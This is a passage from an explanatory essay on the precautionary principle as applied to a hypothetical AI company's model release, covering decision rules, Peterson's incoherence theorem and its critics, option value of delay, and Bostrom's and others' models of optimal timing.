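| Release causes a catastrophe | −99 | 0 |
| Delay causes a catastrophe | 1 | −100 |

Without the last row, the worst result of release is −99 and the worst result of delay is 0, so maximin recommends delay. With the last row, the worst result of delay is −100, so maximin recommends release. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it recommends release even if delay is a thousand times less likely than release to end in catastrophe.

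A related rule, *minimax regret*, has the same problem. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Without the last row, the greatest regret is 99 for release and 1 for delay. Adding the row raises delay's greatest regret to 101, so this rule also switches to release.

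Gardiner could exclude the last row as unrealistic. Hopster, who studies precaution under climate uncertainty, finds that scholars of the principle all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it justifies precaution. The requirement is necessary because one can always imagine a chain of events by which a precaution leads to disaster. But it makes the principle's recommendations depend heavily on a judgment about what is realistic. Gardiner's principle favours release if officials decide that a hostile state's lead is a realistic route to catastrophe, and delay if they don't.

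Steel has a different objection. He reads Gardiner's conditions as confining the principle to precautions that cost very little and are sure to prevent catastrophe. Nearly every decision rule would recommend those precautions, so the principle gives no distinctive guidance in hard cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the easy cases, arguing that the everyday practices of navigators capture people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

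A less extreme form of pessimism works better when both options are dangerous. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes the view that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. A regulator could apply this view by using the most pessimistic credible estimate for each option. The estimate for release is 5%, which gives an expected value of 1 − 5, or −4. If the highest credible estimate of the danger from delay were 1%, delay would have an expected value of −1, and the regulator should choose delay. If that estimate were 6%, delay would have an expected value of −6, and the regulator should choose release. Unlike maximin, this method does not let a tiny probability decide the matter, but it still depends on which experts count as credible.

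### Ruin and catastrophe

In 2014, the risk writer and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors proposed a stricter limit, applying the precautionary principle only to *ruin*, meaning harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. Ordinary risk management is enough for local harms, because the rest of the system survives and people can learn from the mistake.

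The case against gambling with ruin depends on the risk being repeated. If each new frontier model carried an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 0.1% per model, it would be about 90%. Looking at one release at a time can therefore make a policy seem much safer than it is. The benefits of earlier models cannot make up for ruin, since nobody would be left to enjoy them or try again.

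This restriction excludes most of Sunstein's examples, since a stricter arsenic limit cannot ruin the world, but people still disagree about what belongs in the category. Taleb and his co-authors included genetically modified crops because altered plants can spread. Sunstein uses the same crops as an example of danger in both allowing and banning a technology, since cheaper and more nutritious food might prevent many deaths in poor countries.

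Loss of control fits the definition of ruin well, if it is possible at all. Firm A's case fits less well. A pandemic would spread worldwide, but humanity has recovered from pandemics before, so it would be ruin only if it were far worse than any in history. Publishing the weights is irreversible, but that alone does not make the resulting harm irreversible.

Advocates of faster development can also claim that restriction leads to ruin, for instance if a dictatorship used advanced AI to make its rule permanent. Taleb and his co-authors offer a partial answer: trust what has survived for a long time over what is new, which favours nature over modified crops. This rule is less useful for frontier AI, because a world in which one company waits while its rivals keep training models is also new.

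Sunstein later accepted a precautionary principle for catastrophes. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he allowed that regulators who face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign probabilities may sensibly guard against the worst case. They should still consider the cost and avoid steps that create catastrophic risks of their own. This position is close to Steel's. A short delay for Firm A could satisfy the principle, but an indefinite ban might not if it gave a reckless rival the lead.

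When there is a catastrophic risk on each side, Sunstein's principle no longer settles the choice, and the risks must be weighed against each other. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommends balancing costs against benefits as a more principled method than precaution. But balancing requires probabilities, and for Firm A the result depends on which expert's estimate the government uses.

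### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed the *proactionary principle* in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. It starts from people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. More argues that societies learn by experiment. For example, doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. He also thinks regulators overreact to accidents, and blames the FDA's response to a patient's death in a 1999 gene therapy trial for setting back the field in the United States.

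A crude version of this principle would forbid any restriction that might deprive society of important innovations. It would have Sunstein's problem too, because allowing a technology can also deprive society of innovations. If Firm A's model contributed to a pandemic, laboratories would close and governments would probably impose much harsher rules on AI. In the gene therapy case, a death in a trial led to the restrictions, whether or not the FDA overreacted. The crude version would therefore forbid both restricting Firm A and leaving it alone.

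More's actual version avoids paralysis because it requires governments to weigh a restriction's drawbacks, including lost opportunities, and to keep measures proportionate to the likely harm. The European Commission's version of precaution avoids it in much the same way. The main practical difference is that, when the evidence is inconclusive, Firm A may release its model under More's principle but not under a reversed burden. More's default of allowing release needs as much justification as the opposite default, and it is hard to defend where a wrongful approval would do a hundred times as much damage as a wrongful refusal.

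His argument about learning is stronger, but it applies only to mistakes that people can survive and correct. If Firm A offered the model to a few thousand monitored customers, it would discover problems that laboratory tests had missed, and it could withdraw the model if they were serious. If it published the weights instead, it might learn just as much, but it could no longer withdraw the model.

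## The objection that precaution is an incoherent decision rule

Sunstein argued that strong precaution forbids every option. Martin Peterson accepts that a precautionary rule can rank the options, but argues that its ranking breaks other rules of rational choice. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) presents two theorems for this and concludes that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes.

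### Peterson's theorem

In Peterson's framework, a decision-maker chooses between acts, written X, Y and Z. An act's outcome depends on the state of the world, such as whether a would-be attacker can obtain a pathogen. Lower-case letters stand for outcomes, from best to worst. Outcomes such as *a* and *b* are "nonfatal", and those from *p* onwards are "fatal", which only means they are worse than some cut-off. The decision-maker can judge that one outcome is more likely than another, but needs no numerical probabilities.

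The more powerful of the two theorems concerns four conditions:

1. *PP(δ)*, the precautionary condition. Suppose each of two acts may lead to a fatal outcome, the two outcomes are equally bad, and neither is "negligibly unlikely". If one act is "sufficiently more likely" to end that way, the decision-maker should prefer the other.
2. *Archimedes*, the trade-off condition. If a worse nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.
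3. *Dominance*. If X turns out at least as well as Y in every state of the world, the decision-maker does not prefer Y to X.
4. *Total Order*. Preferences are complete (they cover every pair of acts), asymmetric (nobody prefers X to Y and also Y to X) and transitive (anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z).

The theorem is that no ranking of acts can satisfy all four conditions. The letter δ only distinguishes this precautionary condition from three other precautionary conditions that Peterson considers. He thinks it is so weak that it "cannot reasonably be refuted by any advocate of the precautionary principle". He finds the theorem's other three conditions reasonable, so he rejects precaution.

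Stefánsson (2018) gives a proof with weaker assumptions in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. He drops Dominance, keeps only transitivity from Total Order, and weakens Archimedes so that a better chance of a good outcome must at least make up for some added danger, but need not offset it exactly. He also assumes that the likelihood of a fatal outcome can keep rising until the increase counts as sufficient.

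To illustrate the proof, suppose that Firm A could offer its model to progressively wider groups of users. Outcome *a* is a medical breakthrough that saves 2 million lives, *b* is ordinary commercial benefit, and *p* is a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Suppose also that a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of *p* counts as sufficient. These numbers are invented, and the theorem requires only comparisons.

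| Release plan | Chance of pandemic (*p*) | Chance of breakthrough (*a*) | Chance of ordinary benefit only (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ (narrowest) | 1.00% | 20% | 79.00% |
| X₁ | 1.01% | 25% | 73.99% |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| X₁₀ (widest) | 1.10% | 70% | 28.90% |

1. Moving from X₀ to X₁ adds 1,000 expected deaths from a pandemic and saves 100,000 lives in expectation. If any trade-off of this kind is acceptable, this one should be, so X₁ is at least as good as X₀. PP(δ) doesn't object, because the added danger is only 0.01 points.
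2. By the same reasoning, X₂ is at least as good as X₁, and so on up to X₁₀.
3. By transitivity, X₁₀ is at least as good as X₀.
4. But X₁₀ makes a pandemic 0.1 points more likely than X₀ does, which is a sufficient difference, so PP(δ) ranks X₀ above X₁₀. This contradicts step 3.

An official who followed all these conditions would have reason to approve ten small extensions one by one, revoke all ten together, and then start again.

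The government could avoid this problem by deleting "sufficiently", so that any increase in the chance of a pandemic counts. It would then have to choose X₀ over X₁ and give up 100,000 expected lives to avoid 1,000 expected deaths. According to Stefánsson, most people who defend precaution as a decision rule accept some trade-offs because they want to avoid that kind of absolutism.

Peterson's other theorem uses a cruder condition, PP(α), under which two acts that are equally likely to have a fatal outcome are equally good. This conflicts with the principle that, other things being equal, making a worse outcome less likely is an improvement. Suppose two plans each carry a 3% chance of a pandemic, but the pandemic is more likely to be severe under one of them. PP(α) still treats the plans as equally good. A defender can drop the clause about equal likelihoods, so the theorem that uses PP(δ)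 is harder to answer.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Peterson's reply

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), the philosopher Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the theorem but disputes its premises. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem answered in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

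Another objection is that PP(δ), Archimedes and Dominance all compare outcomes, so the decision-maker seems to need a list of the possible ones. Some scholars think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer. Peterson replied that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that someone could rank the outcomes by likelihood and desirability, perhaps after learning more. Boyer-Kassem accepted this for likelihoods, but not for outcomes whose values nobody could ever compare. The objection has little force in Firm A's case, because everyone knows which outcome they fear and the experts disagree about its probability. It has more force for loss of control, where a list drawn up today might leave out the outcome that matters. But Stefánsson points out that nobody has yet produced a plausible and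 precise decision rule for such cases, cautious or otherwise.

Boyer-Kassem mainly objects to the Archimedean condition. He argues that people single out some outcomes as fatal because they think no benefit could make up for them, while the condition implies that some benefit could. Someone who accepts precaution has therefore already rejected the condition, so it is no criticism to say that she contradicts it. Peterson conceded that "the key intuition behind the Archimedean condition is at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows only where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

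He is right about the logic, but rejecting every trade-off means choosing X₀ over X₁ however many lives the breakthrough would save. Stefánsson considers this view too implausible to deserve serious discussion. He observes that most people support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Boyer-Kassem also thinks it may be unfair to weigh an economic gain in one place against deaths in another. That is a good reason not to weigh a pandemic against money, but in the Firm A example the gain is also in lives. Steel argues more narrowly that when people have only rough categories such as "some evidence" and "catastrophic", nobody can say what would *exactly* offset a danger. Stefánsson's weaker condition avoids this problem because it allows the gain to more than make up for the danger.

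The last objection is that PP(δ) misstates the principle, because it depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant that can be repaired in two ways. To put numbers on his example, suppose the first method kills the repair team in one state of the world, which has a 10% chance, and the second kills them in five states, each with a 4% chance. PP(δ) recommends the second method because 4% is less than 10%, even though that method kills the team 20% of the time. If an analyst merges the five states into one, PP(δ) recommends the first method instead.

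Peterson replied that some standard decision rules also depend on how one describes the problem, and that the merged description is better. Boyer-Kassem asked why it is better, and noted that the five states might really differ, for instance because a different device explodes in each. Stefánsson would merge states that have the same outcomes. He accepts that PP(δ) can go wrong when an act has several different fatal outcomes, so he applies it only where there is one. This restriction makes PP(δ) a poor general guide for Firm A, whose model might help with cyberattacks as well as biological weapons. The contradiction remains, because the release plans from X₀ to X₁₀ involve only one fatal outcome, and any general version of the principle that implies PP(δ) in such simple cases leads to it too.

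### Stewart's generalization

Peterson also suggested extending the theorem to options whose values cannot be compared, though Boyer-Kassem doubted this was possible. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends it by replacing the ranking of acts with a *choice function*, which picks out the acceptable options from any set of options. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good, as when someone is torn between patriotism and pacifism and nothing settles which matters more. Stewart also allows for events whose likelihoods cannot be compared.

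His trade-off condition requires only that, for some pair of acts X and Y, Y is acceptable in a choice between the two even though it is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to catastrophe. The two acts must have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely and exactly one of them catastrophic. Under Stewart's version of PP(δ), Y is not acceptable in such a choice, so the two conditions directly contradict each other. The proof doesn't use Dominance, completeness or even transitivity.

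Given this stronger result, a defender can't save PP(δ) by saying that the benefits and dangers of X₁₀ are incomparable with those of X₀ and that either plan is therefore acceptable. But Stewart gets the result from a premise that comes very close to denying the principle. PP(δ) never allows the more dangerous act in such a choice, while the premise says that such an act is acceptable at least once. Boyer-Kassem's point about Archimedes therefore still holds. Someone who thinks that a plan like X₁₀ is never acceptable can reject Stewart's premise without contradicting herself, but she can't hold PP(δ) and make an exception when the benefits are large enough.

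Stewart also describes a rule that combines trade-offs with caution. It first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one credible set of probabilities. It then judges each remaining option on the credible probabilities least favourable to it, and chooses the one with the highest expected value. With a break-even probability of 1%, releasing Firm A's model is best on the lowest expert estimate and delay is best on the highest, so both pass the first stage. The second stage selects delay, provided that delay carries no danger of its own. But the rule is cautious only when the probabilities are disputed, even if a catastrophe is possible. If everyone agrees on them, as in the table of release plans, it maximises expected value and selects X₁₀.

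### Fixed limits and absolute priority

A government could stop the slide from X₀ to X₁₀ with a fixed limit, for example by accepting trade-offs only while the chance of catastrophe stays below 1.05%. Stefánsson shows that such a rule respects transitivity but breaks another condition, which he calls *Sub-alternative Dominance*. Roughly, if one policy is at least as good as another in each of its parts, and the parts don't affect one another, it should be at least as good overall.

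Suppose the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and ten companies each apply to release a model with an independent 0.2% chance of causing one. Each model is well below the limit, and its benefits may justify approval. But the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe is about 2%, so approving them all would violate the same rule. In Stefánsson's example, which is about farm chemicals, a regulator could avoid this conflict only by assessing, all at once, every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval.

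This conflict is awkward in practice, but it does not prove that fixed limits are irrational. Stefánsson allows that it might not count as an inconsistency, and he later acknowledged that many other rules have similar problems when small harms add up. A regulator could cap the total risk for each year and give every model a share, though it would then have to refuse some models that would be acceptable on their own.

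Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, challenges the scope of Stefánsson's results using judgment aggregation theory, which studies how a group can consistently combine its members' opinions on connected questions. In a version of the field's standard puzzle, three experts agree that Firm A's model is dangerous only if it gives novices real help *and* novices can obtain the materials. One expert accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. A majority accepts each claim, yet a majority also denies that the model is dangerous, so the committee is inconsistent even though each expert is consistent. A group's verdicts on the parts of a question can therefore conflict with its verdict on the whole even if nobody uses a precautionary rule, which makes Sub-alternative Dominance a demanding test for any public body.

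Other defenders openly abandon trade-offs. Bartha, DesRoches and Steel propose choosing the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, using ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Their rule always prefers X₀ to X₁. It satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory except continuity, which rules out treating an outcome as too bad to risk for any gain. They defend the rule partly on the practical ground that officials often lack the precise probabilities required for a full calculation.

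Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, objects that most harms come in degrees. If a law treats more than 50 deaths as a catastrophe, some benefit could justify risking 50 deaths, but no benefit could justify even a slight increase in the chance of 51. The fifty-first death can't matter that much more than the fiftieth. If the law leaves the boundary vague, Stefánsson argues, the rule may produce cyclical choices or leave officials with no permissible option. He grants for the sake of argument that human extinction may differ in kind from a narrow escape. Giving absolute priority to preventing extinction is therefore easier to defend than giving it to preventing the pandemic that Firm A's model might cause.

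### Decision rules and procedural rules

All these results concern precaution as a *decision rule*, which selects one act from several. Boyer-Kassem distinguishes two other uses. A *procedural rule* sets conditions on how people decide, and an *epistemic principle* governs what they infer from evidence. Peterson allows for both, and Stefánsson explicitly sets them aside.

Much of the precaution in law is procedural. The Rio Declaration prohibits one reason for delay and doesn't rank the options that remain. Officials can meet the European Commission's requirements to weigh costs and review measures while accepting trade-offs. A rule against treating a passed test as proof of safety limits what regulators can infer from the test. The theorems give no reason to reject any of these rules.

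Whether this objection applies to a reversed burden of proof depends on what the law requires Firm A to prove. Requiring Firm A to produce the evidence, and to lose if the evidence is inconclusive, does not in itself rank acts by their chance of catastrophe. But if Firm A has to show that the chance is below 1% whatever the benefits, the law contains a fixed limit, and a regulator who applies it to one model at a time will face the problem of the ten companies. If the limit instead depends on the losses from wrongful approval and wrongful refusal, as the approval threshold *R*/(*R* + *A*) does, a larger benefit can justify a larger risk, so Peterson's theorem is no objection to the law.

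The theorems also have little bearing on a three-month hold while Firm A runs an uplift study. A government can order the hold without believing that reducing the chance of catastrophe always takes priority, if what it might learn is worth the delay.

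## When waiting is worth its cost

A three-month hold on Firm A's model makes sense if what the government learns is worth more than what the public loses in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed choices of this kind, such as whether to develop a wild landscape. Waiting a year keeps both options open, because the owner can never restore the land after building on it. If better information is coming, waiting therefore has a benefit, called option value, that a simple comparison of gains and losses leaves out.

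### A two-year example

Suppose a model yields a benefit worth 100 in each of two years if it is safe. With a probability of 3% it is dangerous, in which case release brings a loss of 5,000 and no benefit. The expected value of releasing it now is

0.97 × 200 − 0.03 × 5,000 = 44.

Never releasing the model is worth 0, so a regulator choosing only between releasing it now and never releasing it should approve the release. But suppose a year-long study would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The regulator could wait for the result and release the model in the second year only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 0.97 × 100 = 97, more than twice as much as releasing now. It gives up a year of benefits, worth 97 in expectation, to avoid an expected loss of 150.

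Now suppose that only release, not study, can reveal the danger. A year's delay still gives up 97, but the expected loss remains 150, so releasing the model in the second year is worth 97 − 150 = −53. Releasing the model now is therefore better than delaying. The probabilities and stakes are the same in both versions, so the answer changes only because the danger is discovered in a different way.

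Most real studies are useful but imperfect. In the earlier example, 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones pass the test. If the regulator waits a year for the result and releases the model only if it passes, the plan is worth about 62, so waiting is still better than releasing now. If 40% of dangerous models pass, the plan is worth about 32, and the regulator should release the model now. Releasing now becomes the better choice when more than about 32% of dangerous models pass.

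Shorter studies are easier to justify. A perfect year-long study is worth waiting for only if the probability of danger is above about 2%, but for a perfect three-month study the threshold is about 0.5%. Many of the experts who disagree about Firm A would accept the three-month study. The most optimistic expert, who estimates the probability at 0.1%, would not, and given these stakes should accept a delay of no more than 18 days.

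### Learning by study and learning by release

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Industries that have switched would then suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some could not switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

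In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. The probability of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best policy is to start adoption in the industries that would suffer least. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year and the old one's by 2%.

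In this model, if productivity grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower for a better technology, partly because it does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay now loses relatively little of the total. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should instead be adopted faster.

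Acemoglu and Lensman's decision-maker is not particularly risk-averse, so the caution comes from irreversible damage and the prospect of learning more. The crucial assumption is that society learns just as quickly whether every industry uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. That is reasonable for Firm A's model, because an uplift study can test whether the model helps novices without releasing it publicly, but less so for harms that depend on how millions of people change their behaviour.

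*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much depends on that assumption. It compares "lab learning", which needs no real-world use, with "learning by doing", in which only use can reveal harm. In the model, a planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Under learning by doing, wider adoption in the first period makes the planner more likely to discover any harm before the second.

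Learning from adoption can justify adopting AI that the planner expects to do net harm at first. Suppose the AI brings a benefit of 1 a year and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 10 a year. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 15% expects to lose 0.5 in the first year, since 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5. But if a year of full adoption shows whether the AI is harmful, and the planner can then withdraw it if it is, the expected benefit in the second year is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The expected total over the two years is 0.35, so the planner should adopt the AI.

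The table below gives Gans's results on how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt AI without learning more, and a pessimistic planner would not.

| Source of learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; sometimes faster for a pessimist |
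| Laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he thinks are similar to the harms of earlier information technology. In his reversible case, withdrawing AI stops the damage. The case for learning by release therefore fails if the first clear evidence of danger is a pandemic, as does Max More's argument for learning by experiment.

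Gans also explains why laboratory evidence can mislead. Drug trials are informative because a drug works much the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. A trial of AI in a few classrooms might show that students lose motivation, but miss the new ways of teaching that would develop if every school had it. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. For harms like these, a long delay before release could produce little useful evidence.

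### Growth, extinction and deaths during delay

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers how long a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Nobody in the model learns more about the danger, so waiting has no option value.

A simplified calculation, not Jones's own, shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6, on a scale where raising that income by 1% adds 0.01. Suppose also that AI would either kill everyone or multiply everyone's income by 50. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, a year of life at the higher income is worth about 9.9, and people should accept an extinction risk of up to 39%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, a year is worth about 7 and the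 limit is 14%, which even unlimited wealth would barely raise.

Longer lives change the result much more. If AI also doubled people's remaining lifespans, the second limit would rise from 14% to 57%. Jones similarly finds that people should accept far more risk if AI reduces mortality. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's model to include safety research during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. With the corrected code, some pausing was optimal in certain cases.

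Mortality dominates the analysis in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Nick Bostrom asks when it would benefit people now alive to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing. People now have about 40 years left to live on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching now rather than never increases life expectancy if

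(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then assumes that safety research reduces the risk while people wait. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay also loses about 2% of people. The gain is only slightly larger than the loss, and the best delay is about eight months.

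| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Even after the best delay, the risk can still be very high. Solving Bostrom's equations gives a remaining risk of about 19% if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and about 3% if it halves it each year. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life then count for less.

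### Replies to Bostrom

The most influential premise is that only people now alive matter. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if those generations count, very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In the example with an initial risk of 20%, giving the future as much weight as the present would double the benefit of the first year of delay from two points to four, while the cost would stay at two.

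A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong argues that this moral assumption determines the answer of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in advance, and that people now alive also care whether humanity survives them. Bostrom replies that he doesn't claim the assumption is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He adds that governments spend much more on current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but this spending doesn't show that governments are indifferent to extinction. Even moderate concern for the future would lengthen many of the delays his paper finds optimal.

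Another commenter objects to Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient who chooses risky surgery. The patient can refuse, whereas a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would rather live in a world they understand. Bostrom recognises that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, who have more time to wait. But averaging everyone's life expectancy doesn't let anyone refuse the risk.

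An average also doesn't show how the gains and losses are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom lets his probability of doom stand for the expected share of people who die. The simplest version of his model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a plan certain to kill 97% of people while the rest live for 1,400 years. He adds versions in which each extra year of life is worth less than the last, which makes them more cautious.

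Some replies concern outcomes that the model omits. AI might leave most people permanently at the mercy of whoever controls it, which could be worse than death. Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tests the effect of a sharp fall in mortality before the launch but doesn't estimate how likely that is. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer delay worthwhile.

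In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy, but he summarises his practical advice as moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. The first part of that advice does favour speed, and it depends on the assumption about future generations.

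Bostrom's method of counting deaths applies to Firm A, but his figures don't, because Firm A's model will not cure ageing. Suppose the model would eventually prevent 0.1% of all deaths, or 170 a day. A three-month delay would then lead to about 15,500 more deaths, or fewer if other models could prevent some of them. If release has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths, and the delay is worthwhile if it reduces that risk by more than about 15%. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected toll is only 10,000 deaths, so even eliminating the risk would not justify a three-month delay.

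### What makes a pause productive

In the first row of Bostrom's table, safety research does not reduce the danger, so a temporary delay is pointless and he never recommends one. At higher initial risks, he recommends never launching. Firm A's three-month delay is therefore useful only if the company uses the time to work on its filters and the uplift study.

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of slower progress, and diminishing returns after that. On this view, a month's delay between training and release does more for safety than a month's delay before training. The pattern is plausible, but Bostrom doesn't measure it. It also applies only to making the system safer, since secure storage for the weights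 has to be ready before training.

The length of a pause should also depend on what researchers find. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the danger by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a single test can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A regulator could tie the end of Firm A's hold to the result of the uplift study and set a deadline for the study so that the company does not wait indefinitely.

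Limited release can combine use with caution. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause in development. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a trial in a restricted setting, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each one believes. Acemoglu and Lensman would keep the technology out of the industries with the most potential for harm until a disaster seems unlikely enough.

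In the two-year example, suppose the regulator allows 5% of users to use the model in the first year, and that this reveals whether it is dangerous. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, the first year has an expected benefit of about 5 and an expected loss of 7.5. The whole plan is then worth about 94, nearly as much as waiting for the perfect study. But if a single malicious user could cause the full loss, the expected loss is again 150, and the plan is worth about −48.

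Biological weapons are closer to the second case. Firm A could reduce the danger by admitting only vetted hospitals and laboratories, but their staff are not novices, so their use of the model would show little about what novices could do with it. It might still show how often the filters block legitimate work, or whether users can get around them. The uplift study remains the better way to learn about novices.

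A pause can also make matters worse. If chips and training methods keep improving while development stops, the next model may be a much larger jump in capability, and people will have had less experience with weaker ones. A temporary pause may also become permanent, because whoever can end it can always find a reason to wait longer. Option value is a reason against both restrictions that nobody can lift and the release of model weights, which nobody can recall. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make keeping options open the central aim of policy while the course of AI remains uncertain.

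Learning that a model is dangerous is also more useful if there is a safer alternative. Gans warns that developers may concentrate on a few designs, leaving regulators with nothing to switch to when a fault appears. He cites nuclear power, where military needs drove early choices that shaped later reactors at the expense of safety and efficiency. Public funding for neglected designs would make both kinds of learning more valuable.

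Finally, waiting loses value if a rival releases something equally dangerous before the study ends. In the two-year example, waiting for the perfect study was worth 97, compared with 44 for releasing now. If the rival has a probability *r* of releasing before the study ends, and its release would cause the same loss in the same circumstances, waiting is worth 97 − 150*r*, ignoring any benefits from the rival's model. Waiting is then still better than releasing now if *r* is below about 35%. Firm A's rival is six months behind, so a year-long study would probably finish too late. A three-month study would leave the government about three months to apply the findings to both companies.

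## What precaution has cost and saved in other industries

Whether a hold on Firm A's model is worthwhile depends partly on how often warnings turn out to be right and on what people lose while a regulator waits. Governments have decades of experience with both in drugs, chemicals and energy, but most studies of that experience measure only one of two harms, either from allowing something dangerous or from delaying something safe.

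### Missed warnings

In 2001 the EU's European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies. The cases listed by Agriculture XPRT include fish stocks, benzene and mad cow disease. In each case, governments took no preventive action despite an early warning.

The consequences of asbestos use included hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling the fibres, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The cancer usually appears decades after exposure, so by the time enough people had died for a government to be certain of the danger, many of those who would die over the following decades had already been exposed, and a ban could not help them.

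In another case, overfishing caused fisheries in Canada, California and Scotland to collapse, devastating local communities. The people who would have earned less by catching fewer fish as a precaution were largely the same people who lost their living when the fisheries collapsed. Firm A's case is closer to asbestos, because the company earns the revenue and other people bear most of the risk.

The agency asked its authors to judge past decisions in the "spirit of the times" and not with hindsight. That makes the individual verdicts fairer, but it doesn't correct for how the cases were chosen. The agency could have written the same book whether regulators had ignored 14 warnings that all came true or 1,400 equally alarming warnings of which 14 came true. In the second case, acting on every warning would have produced 1,386 needless restrictions. The case studies are good evidence that ignoring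 a warning can be disastrous, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Thalidomide in the United States

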